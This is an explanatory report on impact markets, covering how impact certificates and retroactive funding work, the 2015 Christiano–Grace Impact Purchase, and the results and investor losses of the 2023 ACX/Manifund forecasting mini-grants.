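# Trials of impact markets for AI safety and effective-altruist projects

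## What an impact market is and how its parts fit together

In an impact market, investors fund charitable work up front, and a philanthropist pays them back later if the work turns out well. Participants trade impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for a project's good effects. Someone who holds a tenth of a project's certificates is entitled to a tenth of whatever anyone later pays for those effects. Since 2015, a few small groups have tried such markets, or parts of them, on projects ranging from blog posts to AI safety research. Most of these groups are part of, or close to, effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good.

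The founder needs money to carry out a project. The investor buys the project's certificates before anyone knows the results and hopes to sell them for more. The retroactive funder is a philanthropist who later looks at what the project achieved and buys the certificates if the achievement seems worth the price. With an ordinary (prospective) grant, a foundation forecasts whether the work will succeed and pays for it in advance. In an impact market, investors do the forecasting, and the foundation judges the results and pays afterward.

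### One certificate from first sale to final purchase

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), gave a worked example in March 2024. A team asks for $50,000 to lobby for an animal rights law in Norway. Alexander, as a grantmaker, turns the team down because he expects the lobbying to fail. An investor who disagrees pays $25,000 for half of the certificates, and a second investor pays $25,000 for the other half. The law passes. The investors take their certificates to an animal rights charity that regularly funds such campaigns and has a good sense of their worth. The charity decides that it would have spent up to $75,000 to get such a law, and pays the investors that sum. Each receives $37,500, a profit of 50 per cent.

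If the law had failed, the charity would have paid nothing and both investors would have lost their money. People who pay $50,000 for a chance at $75,000 avoid losing money on average only if that chance is at least two in three. If the chance were one in two, they would need a buyer willing to pay $100,000. The retroactive funder's price therefore determines how risky a project investors will back, and a funder who wants them to back projects that will probably fail has to pay well over cost for the ones that succeed.

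Manifund, whose website hosted several of the trials, describes the general stages in its explainer *Impact certificates*. A founder posts a proposal with a minimum funding amount, and investors bid for shares in an auction. If the bids fall short of the minimum, the project does not go ahead and bidders keep their money. If they reach it, work starts, and investors can meanwhile sell certificates to one another (secondary trading). When the work ends, philanthropists may offer to buy the certificates. The minimum is there because some projects can achieve nothing with only part of their budget. In *Impact Markets: The Annoying Details*, a July 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a charity that must build a $500,000 factory before it can make any medicine, and so has no use for $400,000.

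The price of some of a project's certificates implies a price for all of them, which is the project's valuation. In Manifund's illustration, an investor pays $3,000 for half of a pandemic-forecasting project, a valuation of $6,000, and collects $9,000 when a foundation later values the project at $18,000. Founders may also keep a portion and sell it to the foundation themselves. Alexander was torn about this because it would reward people for starting good charities, but if founders generally kept half, every project would cost philanthropists twice as much.

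A philanthropist who pays after the law has already passed gets little from the credit alone. As Alexander pointed out, Harvard will not give a department chair to someone who bought the certificate for another person's malaria drug. Ben Kuhn, who sold a certificate in 2015, had a better explanation. The buyer pays to give the seller an incentive to do more work of the kind the buyer wants, and the certificate is a record that keeps the seller from selling more than 100 per cent of the same good deed. A philanthropist who considers only the current deal therefore has no reason to pay, but paying makes sense as a way to attract the next investors.

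Certificates resemble older arrangements such as prizes, social impact bonds and company stock. A prize also pays for results, but on its own it gives the founder no money before the work starts. Under a social impact bond, a government or foundation repays the investors in a social programme. According to *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* (Drescher, 2023), these bonds usually pay out based on specific measured outcomes and are seldom traded. A certificate, by contrast, covers a project's whole effect, and its holders can trade it. Company stock is a stake in an organisation, often with a vote, whereas a certificate covers one piece of work and carries no control. *Why certificates?* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) compares buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share in the carmaker.

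### Where the idea came from

In a passage on the archive page *Paul Christiano*, Alexander counts at least five independent inventions of the idea, including the social impact bonds of a New Zealand economist in 1988 and the "certificates of impact" that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace then began to buy certificates with real money. *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) set a first deadline of March 25, 2015, and *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) put the last round in December.

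Christiano and Grace bought only finished work, so someone else had to supply the capital to begin. In *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), they acknowledged this and suggested that small successes might grow step by step, or that the people doing the work might finance it themselves. The other option is for investors to supply the capital.

In July 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worked with others on a version called retroactive public goods funding, which the company Optimism published. As Matuschak summarises in *Retroactive public goods funding*, people are often much surer of a project's value in hindsight, so a body called a results oracle commits to rewarding projects that have proved their worth. The oracle could pay through a token for each project. On the wiki of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Leo (2023) reports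 the group's observation that trading these tokens amounts to a prediction market on how much the oracle will pay.

In his 2022 post, Alexander accepted this theory and considered how to run an impact market in practice. He leaned towards divisible shares with a minimum funding level, sold to fairly ordinary people, with a few very large philanthropists as the final buyers. The later ACX trials kept the divisible shares, but it was harder to find very large philanthropists to act as final buyers.

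### The case for the design

The argument for impact markets rests mostly on the claim that judging results is easier than forecasting them. Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that a grantmaker with no training in epidemiology has to decide which disease programmes will work, and has no easy way of finding out what the world's epidemiologists think. Afterwards, it is easier to see that penicillin worked and flying cars did not. Kuhn compared paying for results with buying a shirt in a shop, where the customer chooses among finished shirts and the tailor bears the loss if the cloth runs out. The claim is weaker for preventive work. Alexander himself asked how anyone would score lobbying against pandemics, where success means that no pandemic happens. The retroactive funder would still have to estimate something that nobody can observe.

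An impact market still requires forecasts, but investors make them and lose their own money when they are wrong. Alexander's example shows how this could benefit both investors and funders. Suppose that any number of malaria charities want $1 million each, that a quarter of them will succeed, and that each success does $5 million of good. A foundation that cannot tell them apart spends $4 million on average to get one success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends only $2 million. Any price between $2 million and $4 million for the successful project benefits them both. At $3 million, for instance, the investor makes a $1 million profit and the foundation saves $1 million.

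That gain comes entirely from the investor's better judgment. An investor who picks no better than the foundation also spends $4 million per success, which leaves no gain to share unless the foundation will pay extra to avoid the risk of failure. Drescher reports that many governments and large foundations use outcome-based funding for that reason.

An impact market may cost philanthropists more than a grant would when everyone can already see that a project is good. If a $1 million project will plainly do $5 million of good, the quickest investors can buy its certificates for $1 million and resell them for nearly $5 million without having discovered anything. Philanthropists then pay nearly $5 million for a project they could have funded with a $1 million grant. Alexander had no good remedy. An auction would give the surplus to the founder instead of the investors, but philanthropists would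 still pay it. The design is therefore most useful for projects that informed people disagree about or that no large funder has examined.

Drescher, a cofounder of the impactmarkets.io team, emphasises projects that funders don't review. There are so many independent researchers and very small organisations, each needing so little money, that a large foundation would spend more on reviewing them than the grants are worth. The foundation therefore reasonably ignores them all, including the good ones. But someone who knows one of these researchers well can judge that one case at little expense. A promise of later payment gives such people a reason to use their knowledge, and the foundation can pay them a premium and still spend less than it would on hiring specialists.

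Impact markets appeal to founders because no single grantmaker can stop a project. One public proposal reaches every investor on the site, which Manifund compares to the Common App, the form that lets American students apply to many colleges at once. Projects still depend on grantmakers, however, because investors have to guess what the final buyers will want. If there is one large buyer, and it loses interest in tropical diseases after investors have backed a malaria project, the investors lose everything, however good the work was. Alexander's ideal was a large number of philanthropists with open-ended commitments, so that no one buyer's change of mind would matter, though he thought a market could more plausibly end up that way than start that way. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* objects that investors share in a project's gains without paying for any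 damage it does, which could make harmful gambles profitable.

### The organisers and the trials

ACX covers science, psychiatry, politics, AI and other subjects, and many of the founders and investors in these trials are its readers. Alexander also runs ACX Grants, which makes prospective grants. In 2022 he reported that it had received 656 applications, of which he could fund 38. Chen (2026), in *What happened to impact markets*, suggests that Alexander disliked picking the winners himself and wanted a mechanism to do it for him.

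Austin Chen cofounded Manifund, an American charity that grew out of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. The charity was originally meant to let Manifold's traders donate their winnings. According to Chen, Manifund itself began with an explicit mandate to make impact markets happen, and Chen and Rachel Weinberg built the first version of the site in under two weeks. It has since added open fundraising and regranting, in which chosen individuals get a budget to make grants on their own judgment. Manifund reports that it has sent $18 million to 520 projects across all its programmes.

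The trials, in order of date:

- March to December 2015: Christiano and Grace buy certificates for finished work in the Impact Purchase.
- 2022: a team pays retroactively for good posts on the EA Forum.
- January to October 2023: ACX and Manifund run the forecasting mini-grants, with certificates on sale before the work begins.
- February to September 2023: Manifund offers certificates to entrants in an essay contest on AI held by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.
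- By September 2023: the impactmarkets.io team opens AI Safety Impact Markets, which scores donors on their early choices and sells no certificates.
- By September 2023: hypercerts, impact certificates in a standard digital format that states what work, by whom and when, they cover, are in circulation.
- November 2023 to January 2024: ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, holds an essay contest with certificates.
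- December 2023 to February 2024: the Manifold Community Fund offers monthly prizes for projects that help Manifold's community.
- December 2023 to December 2024: ACX Grants 2024 adds a market, open from March 2024, for proposals that Alexander did not fund.

The closing dates for the ChinaTalk, Manifold and ACX Grants rounds are the planned dates from Manifund's review of 2023. Manifund also lists EA Community Choice and Leo's microgrants among the rounds run through an impact market.

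Five tests show how far each trial got. The first and most basic is participation, since a market needs founders, investors and a retroactive funder at the same time. Manifund found the retroactive funder the hardest to recruit. The second is whether investors staked enough money to pay for real work or only enough for a demonstration. The third is secondary trading, because a certificate's price can't show outsiders how a project is going if the certificate never changes hands. The fourth is retroactive payment, which investors expect when they buy certificates. If no buyers appear, investors are less likely to return. The fifth is whether the market produced better funding decisions than prospective grants would have. That is the reason for having a market, but it is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the funding (the counterfactual). A project that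 a grantmaker would have funded anyway, or that its founder would have done for nothing, is not evidence for the market, even if it succeeded.

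## Buying finished work in the 2015 Impact Purchase

The Impact Purchase tried only the last step of an impact market. Christiano and Grace acted as retroactive funders with a budget of $10,000, and there were no investors.

Christiano and Grace (2015) announced plans for ten rounds of $1,000 each. Applicants described something good they had done and named an asking price. The organisers estimated how much good each project had done, and an auction used those estimates and the asking prices to decide what they bought and for how much. They would buy no more than half of any project, and unsold applications stayed in for later rounds. The organisers paid only for results. When a reader asked about someone who had bought a lottery ticket for charity at very good odds and lost, they replied that the certificate would be worth nothing after the draw.

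### Why honest asking prices should win

If the organisers had paid what people asked, sellers would have had a reason to ask for more than the least they would accept. *The (reverse) auction* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) describes an auction in which asking for more cannot get anyone a higher offer. The organisers start with a very high offer per unit of good and lower it until the sellers who would still accept use up the budget.

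In a simplified example, the organisers have $1,000 and judge that Ana, Bea and Carl have each done 100 units of good. Ana would sell for $200, Bea for $300 and Carl for $700. At $10 a unit, each would get $1,000, but the total of $3,000 is three times the budget, so the rate has to fall. Carl drops out below $7 a unit because he would get less than $700. At $5 a unit, Ana and Bea get $500 each, which uses up the budget.

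Ana gains nothing by exaggerating her price. If she asks for $450, she still gets $500. If she asks for $600, she drops out when the rate falls below $6 and misses a sale that would have left her $300 better off. Carl also gains nothing by asking for less than he wants. If he says $300, all three stay in until the rate reaches about $3.33, and he has to sell his certificate for $333 when he wanted at least $700. Kuhn explained that his own stated price affected only whether he sold.

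Selling a certificate takes nothing away from the world, so it is hard to say what a seller's true minimum price could be. The organisers argued in *Losing a certificate* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) that sellers should treat a sale as if it undid the good they had done. A companion page, *Certificates of impact* (Christiano and Grace, 2015), suggests considering how much money it would take to do something else equally good. Someone who believes that their blog post did as much good as an $800 donation should therefore refuse less than $800 for the whole certificate, or less than $400 for half. The seller could then donate the money to replace the good that the sale had notionally undone.

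If everyone followed this rule, the price of a certificate would settle at the cost of producing a little more of the same good, which would equal what donors were willing to pay for it. But the rule depends on sellers following it, and a seller who cares only about consequences has reason to accept any sum, because the blog post stays online either way. *Losing a certificate* acknowledges this, and adds that an offer below the minimum may be a sign that the seller should return the money.

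### The first round

Two people had applied at one point before the deadline, and by the end of the round there were eight submissions from five people. They included teaching at a summer programme, mentoring, getting papers translated into Portuguese, research comparing the stimulant modafinil with caffeine, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, and a $100 donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) announced two purchases: $600 for 50 per cent of Kuhn's review of the evidence on donation matching, and $400 for 3 per cent of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel. At those prices, the whole review was worth $1,200 and all of the party organising about $13,300.

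The organisers measured both projects in dollars of extra donations from effective altruists and similar donors. For Kuhn's review, they guessed that these groups moved about $500,000 a year through matching drives, that a complete understanding of matching would improve this by $6,000 a year, and that the review provided a thirtieth of that understanding. Over three years, the review's contribution comes to $600.

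The organisers counted about 1,300 guests at the parties and valued each at $15 of extra donations. They thought central organisation had doubled the scale of the event and gave it half of the credit for the doubling, so Habryka's share was a quarter of the total, or $4,875, which they rounded up to $5,000. Almost every number here is a guess, but only the ratio between projects mattered for the auction, so the organisers would have bought the same things even if they had overestimated everything by a factor of three.

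The organisers paid $600 for half of work estimated to have done $600 of good, or $2 per dollar of good. They also paid $400 for 3 per cent of work estimated to have done $5,000 of good, or about $2.67 per dollar. A single auction rate would have made these prices equal, and the results post gives no reason for the difference. Kuhn reported that, by the organisers' estimates, they had paid almost double what the same good would have cost through the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He attributed this to the small number of sellers and expected the markup to shrink.

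### Later rounds and the first resales

The second round drew twelve submissions and led to one purchase. According to *impact purchase round 2* (Christiano and Grace, 2015), the organisers paid $1,000 for one seventieth of Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean's part in founding EA Melbourne, a local effective altruism group, in 2013. The organisers valued Melbourne's whole effective altruism community at $100,000 a year for at least five years and credited the formal group with about a tenth of that. This came to at least $50,000, and they settled on $70,000. They paid $1 per dollar of estimated donations, about half the earlier rate.

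Two outside buyers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum user called Larks, joined in the third round. The organisers had offered to send project descriptions to anyone interested and to take buy orders, and *Purchasing certificates* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) welcomed buyers whose values differed from the organisers'. The two buyers spent $1,600 in total, including $700 paid to the organisers for certificates from the first round.

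| Round | Buyer | Certificate | Paid | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisers | 50% of Kuhn's review | $600 | $1,200 |
| 1 | Organisers | 3% of Habryka's party organising | $400 | $13,300 |
| 2 | Organisers | 1/70 of founding EA Melbourne | $1,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | Organisers | Another 1/70 of founding EA Melbourne | $1,700 | $119,000 |
| 3 | Larks | 9.9% of the party organising ($300 to the organisers, $700 to Habryka) | $1,000 | $10,100 |
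| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | One third of Kuhn's review, from the organisers | $400 | $1,200 |
| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | 0.4% of founding EA Melbourne | $200 | $50,000 |

The organisers resold certificates, though on a tiny scale. They broke even on the one-third of Kuhn's review that they sold and lost $100 on the parties. They had not expected a profit, and said they resold because they wanted a more liquid market.

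The prices are weak evidence of what the projects were worth. In the third round, one buyer valued EA Melbourne at $119,000 and another at $50,000. The organisers' own implied valuation had risen by 70 per cent in a month, although they still estimated that the group's work had done $70,000 of good. The valuation rose because resales had increased their budget from $1,000 to $1,700, and they spent all of it on a share the same size as before.

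The organisers had spent $5,000 of the $10,000 when they announced the last round. *Rounds 1 – 5* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) reports purchases in each of the first five rounds, ranging from research blog posts to translation and outreach.

The organisers planned to spend the other $5,000 in December, and they dropped the auction. Under the new rules in *Final round of the impact purchase*, a seller sent one sentence about the work, a link if there was one, and a price. The organisers or other buyers could accept the price or make a counteroffer. Sellers could still back out.

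The auction had taken too much of everyone's time, and the organisers had concluded that its incentives would never be very good with several buyers and repeated rounds. A reader objected that competition among buyers should improve incentives, as it does on the stock market. Christiano agreed that it generally does, but said that the specific guarantee of honesty breaks down quickly. Once the organisers publish a price, selling at a low price can leave a seller worse off than not selling, because later buyers will see that price. Kuhn's review may be an example, because Cotton-Barratt paid exactly the valuation that the first round had set. In the example above, Ana would have a reason to hold out for more than $200 if she hoped to sell the other half next month.

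### Evaluation, shared credit and a shortage of sellers

The organisers found it hard to evaluate projects meaningfully while keeping the work short enough to be worthwhile for $1,000 a round. After the first round, they expected this to become easier. They hoped that established prices for research blogging would give them a basis for comparison, and they expected to reuse common estimates, such as the value of attracting one new person to effective altruism.

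The submissions stayed too varied for that to help much. In the third round, someone offered a 90-minute computer science session for 25 young children. To compare it with the other projects, the organisers imagined two million such sessions and measured the result against the American research budget. They arrived at a value of about $5 and called the exercise ridiculous. For a blog post on finding a job, they contacted a few readers, estimated that the post had raised people's earnings by $200,000, and counted a tenth of that.

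Even careful buyers could disagree sharply about a project's value. Larks estimated what it would cost the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, to produce something like the thesis chapter on moral enhancement and the complexity of human values, and concluded that the chapter was worth a good deal. The organisers doubted its content so much that they did not finish evaluating it. In a market, the more optimistic buyer can buy despite such a disagreement, but Larks bought a share of the parties instead because the price was better.

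Dividing credit was a problem from the start. One reader of the announcement pointed out that several people had probably each saved Harvard's effective altruism group from collapse. If each of them priced their contribution at the full value of everything the group later achieved, a buyer would pay for the same good several times. The organisers first said that they would avoid collaborative projects, then found that nearly everything was collaborative to some degree, including a donation to GiveDirectly, which depends on the charity's own work.

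From the second round, the organisers let people sell their own part of any project and priced the parts cautiously. For example, they might pay $10 for a cake but only $2 for the ingredients and $3 for the labour. A group could sell the whole project if its members agreed unanimously on what to do with the money. This arrangement protected the buyers from paying twice, but it underpaid people who could not get their collaborators to agree. *Impact evaluations* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) routinely applies similar caution to anything the organisers could not observe.

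Sellers were scarce too. By December few new people applied each month unless the organisers tried to attract them, which was one reason they gave for finishing in a single round. They shortened the application to a few minutes and encouraged people to submit blog posts at optimistic prices. Kuhn had already tried to help by writing a post about his sale, which he then offered for sale too. The organisers declined to evaluate it because buying an advertisement for their own scheme seemed too self-serving.

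### Who pays for the work beforehand

Christiano and Grace gave several reasons for judging finished work instead of proposals. *Projections vs. Evaluations* says in its summary that evaluating takes fewer resources than predicting, that funders need not check whether grantees are keeping to a plan, that people are rewarded for doing good work instead of for raising money well, and that evaluations leave behind information others can use. Linda Linsefors added an argument from the applicant's side in *The Case for Impact Purchase* (2020). Linsefors described waiting a few months for a suitable grant round to open and about two more for a decision, whereas someone who plans to sell finished work can start work at once.

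The Impact Purchase supports only part of this case. Evaluating projects was possible, but it was neither cheap relative to the sums involved nor very reliable. Only people who already have the money can start at once. The organisers' suggestion that workers or small donors could finance modest projects fits what they bought. A person can write a literature review or organise parties in their spare time, but a possible sale for a few hundred dollars would not pay for a year of full-time research.

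A reader of the announcement argued that the payments were so small compared with the cost of starting anything that the organisers would probably reward work that was going to happen anyway. The organisers replied that they largely expected to. EA Melbourne, which received more of their money in the first three rounds than any other project, began two years before the Impact Purchase existed, so the payment cannot have caused it. Another reader argued that if certificates make a project only 10 per cent more likely, a buyer should pay only 10 per cent of its value. Christiano replied that he disagreed with the word "should". The organisers were trying to establish full prices for good work, including labour that altruists often give at a discount, and hoped these prices would guide what people did next.

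Evidence about what the sellers did next is limited. Carey said that the money would help him study machine learning, and McLean planned to put his into the effective altruism community in San Francisco. But a lasting incentive requires repeat buyers. Kuhn wrote in April 2015 that if the organisers stopped at the end of the year and nobody replaced them, the incentive would disappear and hardly anyone would care who owned half of his post.

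## Selling shares in advance in the 2023 forecasting mini-grants

In the 2023 forecasting mini-grants, ACX and Manifund brought in investors to supply the starting capital that the Impact Purchase had lacked. Founders sold certificates before starting their projects, then worked for about six months. Five judges then decided what each project had been worth.

### How the auction set a price

A bid in Manifund's auction consists of a sum of money and a valuation, which is the highest price for the whole project at which the bidder will buy. Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until they contain enough money to buy every certificate on offer. All successful bidders pay the same price, set by the lowest accepted valuation.

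In one of Manifund's examples, a team that wants to forecast pandemics needs at least $5,000 and receives four bids.

| Money offered | Valuation bid | Share received |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 16.7% |
| $3,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | 33.3% |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | None |

At a valuation of $10,000, the first bidder's $1,000 would buy only a tenth of the project, so the valuation has to fall. At $8,000, the first two bidders' combined $4,000 would buy half. At $6,000, the first three bidders' combined $6,000 buys the whole project. The fourth bidder gets nothing, and the team receives $1,000 more than its minimum.

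If each bidder had paid their own valuation instead, the three would have received about 81 per cent of the certificates, and the team would have raised the same $6,000 and kept the rest. But bidders who must pay what they bid have a reason to bid low. With a single price, investors can bid their full valuation and will often pay less. The lowest successful bidder still has a reason to bid low, because that bid sets the price.

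Bids can also meet the minimum without buying the whole project. If two investors offer $2,000 and $3,000 at a valuation of $10,000, the team gets the $5,000 it needs to start and the investors own half the project. The other half stays on sale at the same valuation. If two investors instead offer $2,000 each at a valuation of $5,000, the sale fails because their $4,000 is $1,000 short of the minimum, even though it would have bought 80 per cent of the project. Both investors keep their money.

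Founders could also set a minimum valuation below which they would not sell. Someone who worked on the auction explained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that founders were in effect deciding in advance which prices to accept. They had to decide before anyone knew how much a successful forecasting project might sell for.

### What Alexander promised investors

Any project that aimed to improve people's knowledge of the future was eligible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, Alexander invited founders to ask for between $250 and $20,000 and said that requests of $5,000 or less had the best chance. Investors had to meet the wealth or income test for accredited investors under US law.

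Alexander originally promised to spend $20,000 or three times the total invested, whichever was less, and to divide it among the projects in proportion to their worth. In his example, three projects raise $5,000 each. He later values them at $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000, so he pays $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. Investors in the second project lose $1,000 even though Alexander thinks it did four times as much good as it cost.

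Because the budget was fixed, investors were competing with one another, and Alexander warned that they would lose money on average if they put in more than $20,000 in total. An anonymous donor then offered a second $20,000. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update* that he would take it only if he found enough good projects to spend it on, so investors could count on $20,000 and hope for $40,000.

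Manifund lists 29 projects for the round, and 18 of them found investors. The 18 included a podcast, a Telegram bot for Manifold's betting site, a spreadsheet add-on, a comparison of forecasting sites, and a blog about global catastrophes. Investors paid $33,220 in total, more than the guaranteed $20,000.

### What the judges paid

The judges were Alexander, Chen, Nathan Young, someone who goes by Drethelin, and Marcus Abramovitch, then the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold. Each put a dollar value on every project. Alexander dropped the plan to divide a fixed sum in proportion and offered to buy each project's certificates at the median of the five values.

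The medians totalled $21,125. By that measure, 17 of the 18 projects were worth less than investors had paid for them. Alexander and Chen thought this was too harsh on two projects they especially liked, so they paid more than the median for both. That raised the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Alexander compared this success rate of about one in six with 35 per cent for ordinary venture capital.

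The results on Astral Codex Ten, together with Manifund's record of payments to the OPTIC tournament, give these figures for the four projects that received the most:

| Project | Investors paid | Valuation at first sale | Final valuation | Investors received | Founder received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality and effective altruism classes | $300 | $300 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $0 |
| OPTIC | $3,901 | $5,000 | $9,200 | $7,178 | $2,022 |
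| Manifolio | $4,000 | $5,333 | $9,200 | $6,900 | $2,300 |
| Superforecasters and long-term effects | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Less than $1 |

The classes were the only project to make a profit at the judges' median. Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, planned workshops there on clear reasoning and effective altruism for about ten students, but 60 came. Benjamin Cosman had bought the whole project for $300 and got 25 times that back. Morawski had kept no certificates, so he earned nothing from the project's success. Alexander regretted this and offered to reimburse some of Morawski's other expenses.

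OPTIC was a forecasting tournament for university students, and 31 people competed in its pilot. Saul Munn, one of its three founders, kept 22 per cent of the certificates. The largest investor, Domenic Denicola, turned $3,306 into $6,072. Denicola also introduced the founders to a colleague who looked after Google's internal prediction market and travelled to Boston to give a talk. Supporters of impact markets hope that investors will help the projects they invest in like this, but Manifund reported in its review of 2023 that this had seldom happened.

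Manifolio calculates how much to bet on Manifold, given a user's balance and their estimate of the true probability. It uses the Kelly formula, which balances the chance of profit against the risk of going broke. The judges liked the tool but marked it down because few people used it and the site's bets were in play money. Its investors made 72.5 per cent. One of them was Chen, who was also a judge, one of the final buyers and a part-owner of Manifold, which stood to benefit from the tool. Alexander allowed this, partly because the round was a test and partly because Chen was still giving away more than he gained.

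For his project, David Rhys-Bernard collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people about the effects of seven randomised experiments. He found that expert forecasters did better than academics by some measures, and that forecasters greatly overestimated how closely long-run results follow short-run ones. The judges ranked the project among the five best, but its investors lost a third of their $3,000.

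### How much investors lost

Investors spent $33,220 on the certificates that founders sold to them. The organisers paid out $31,125, but this also bought the certificates that founders had kept, so the difference of about 6 per cent between the two sums does not measure the investors' loss.

Munn and William Howard, who made Manifolio, received $4,322 of the final payments between them, so investors got back at most about $26,800, a loss of at least 19 per cent. The true loss was larger if other founders also kept certificates. By Alexander's figures, the first sales implied a total value of about $45,000 for all the certificates. That value fell by 31 per cent to $31,125, and would have fallen by 53 per cent without the extra $10,000 for OPTIC and Manifolio.

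The four projects in the table account for $27,900 of the $31,125 that the organisers paid. The organisers bought the other 14 for $3,225 altogether. Investors had put about $22,000 into those 14, so they lost at least 85 per cent on them. One founder who had raised $540 admitted that he had released none of the code, models, data or paper he had promised, and that he had greatly overestimated how much of his time the money could buy.

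Chen thought the headline figures made the investors look worse than they were. The largest investment of the round was $8,000, of which $7,400 came from a member of the founder's family. Chen considered this more like a founder keeping certificates than an outsider choosing a project. Without that money, investors paid about $25,800 and got back at most $26,800, which is close to breaking even. But $7,200 of their gains came from Cosman's $300 purchase, and the other investors together still lost at least 24 per cent.

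These losses are only partly evidence of bad judgment. Investors had bid beyond the guaranteed budget after Alexander warned them about that budget, and some did not expect to profit. One who put in $2,000 and was due $1,489 said he had already been considering charity and willingly overspent. Denicola, who normally gives almost nothing to charity, was also content not to make money. People who don't mind losing money have less reason to be careful than the investors in Alexander's original argument.

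### The project nobody wanted to buy and the one nobody funded

The $8,000 went to a project that subsidised betting on important topics on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. The founder did what he had proposed, but the judges couldn't see why these markets were better than the many others already on Polymarket, and they thought there was already enough evidence on how real-money markets compare with play-money ones. Alexander counted this outcome against the investors, but most of the money came from the founder's family, so the outcome is weak evidence about how well independent investors could anticipate the judges' views.

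One reader suggested that the judges should have written a paragraph about each proposal before the auction. A note saying the judges saw little use in more Polymarket subsidies might have saved $8,000. The organisers replied that writing notes on hundreds of applications would take longer than choosing grants. They also hoped future markets would have many buyers, so that investors could rely on what they already knew about each buyer's tastes. Another reader proposed charging investors or founders for a first impression, so that the judges would write only notes that someone would pay for.

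A third reader pointed out that investors want a higher return for taking on more risk, and part of the risk here was not knowing what the judges liked. The judges already knew their own preferences, so they gained nothing by paying investors to guess them. Having many buyers, as Alexander wanted, would reduce this cost.

Marcel, the founder of the Base Rate Times, wanted to present prediction-market forecasts in the style of a newspaper, and he set a minimum valuation of $20,000. Nobody invested, so he built the site with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000, more than their median valuation of any funded project except Morawski's classes. It received nothing because only projects that had raised money from investors were eligible.

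Alexander saw this as a failure of the market. He argued that Marcel could have requested and received the cost of making the site, up to $6,000, in an ordinary grant round. But Chen wrote in his judging notes, *Austin's Scores*, that the proposal had originally looked to him like a scam or far too grandiose, and a grantmaker with the same reaction would have turned it down too.

The investors were right about the price, since anyone who bought at $20,000 would have lost 70 per cent. The investor who had put in $2,000 argued that the mistake was Marcel's, and that in a real market Marcel could have kept all his certificates and sold them for $6,000 at the end. Chen agreed that the project should have been eligible and planned to change the rule. Still, Marcel built the site without outside money, so it didn't need a grant or a certificate to exist.

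Morawski sold every share for a twenty-fifth of its later value. Marcel made the opposite mistake and asked for more than three times what the judges thought his site was worth. A reader proposed that every founder should sell 75 per cent of a project and keep 25 per cent, which would have given Morawski $1,875 of the final payment. The auction's builders liked the idea of such a default. A default would not have helped Marcel, who would still have had to accept a lower price.

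### Devansh Mehta's unfinished project

The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta, an investigative journalist. His original proposal, *Verifying and Quantifying the Outcomes of Nonprofits*, was to compare the costs and benefits of three charities in Auroville, a commune in southern India, by the end of August. He asked for at least $4,250, with $3,000 to pay evaluators and $1,250 for a prize for the charity with the best results.

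By the middle of the round, Mehta had changed his plan and was turning reports from Indian community news organisations into impact certificates. The reports described local problems that journalists had helped to resolve, such as unpaid wages or absent teachers. Buyers would be able to pay for these successes through a site called VoiceDeck. By September he had a design and some code for turning the reports into hypercerts, but no working prototype and no sales, and he gave himself 8 out of 10.

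Mehta said the funders of a regular grant would be aghast at how far he had moved from his proposal. Paying for results allows such changes but makes it harder to say what investors own. Mehta's main investor, Carl Saldanha, had bought certificates in an evaluation of three charities and now held part of an online marketplace for journalism.

Abramovitch valued the project at $50,000, more than twice the sum of the median valuations for all 18 projects. The other four judges gave relatively low figures, and the median was $1,000. Alexander acknowledged the work and ambition but was confused by the plan and thought the case for using a blockchain was weak. He said it had been hard enough to start a small impact market among rich people who love strange institutions.

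Abramovitch explained that he was estimating what the results were worth, regardless of what they had cost to produce, which was also why he had given many projects nothing. He thought Mehta had overcome the first obstacles and had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of creating something worth more than $1 million. Five per cent of $1 million is $50,000, a figure Chen had called crazy for design sketches and some code. Chen found it almost reasonable once Abramovitch described it as a small chance of a large success, but he still objected that Abramovitch was mostly paying for what the project might achieve later.

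The rules could be read either way on whether judges would reward what a project had already achieved or what it might achieve later. Alexander had told founders that only work completed by September 1 would count. But judges were instructed to consider the current state of an unfinished project and what it suggested about future results. A project that was 95 per cent complete, for example, should score slightly less than a finished one. Denicola complained that investors had not known which approach the judges would take.

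Using the median also made a large difference. If the organisers had paid the average of the five values, Mehta's project would have received at least $10,000 even if the other four judges had valued it at nothing. The median limits the damage that one mistaken judge can do, but it also means that a single enthusiast has no effect. In an open market, that enthusiast could buy the certificates. One reader calculated that half of the 18 projects would have made a profit if each judge had been able to buy separately and could afford everything they wanted. The most optimistic buyer is sometimes wrong, but only that buyer bears the loss.

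Alexander felt that he had failed Mehta. Certificates were supposed to free him from predicting whether strange and ambitious ideas would succeed, but he had ended up predicting anyway. He therefore let Mehta and Saldanha either take the $1,000 valuation immediately or keep their certificates and sell them to him when the project had gone as far as it would go. If they waited, he would pay nothing if the project had failed and up to $10,000 if it had succeeded.

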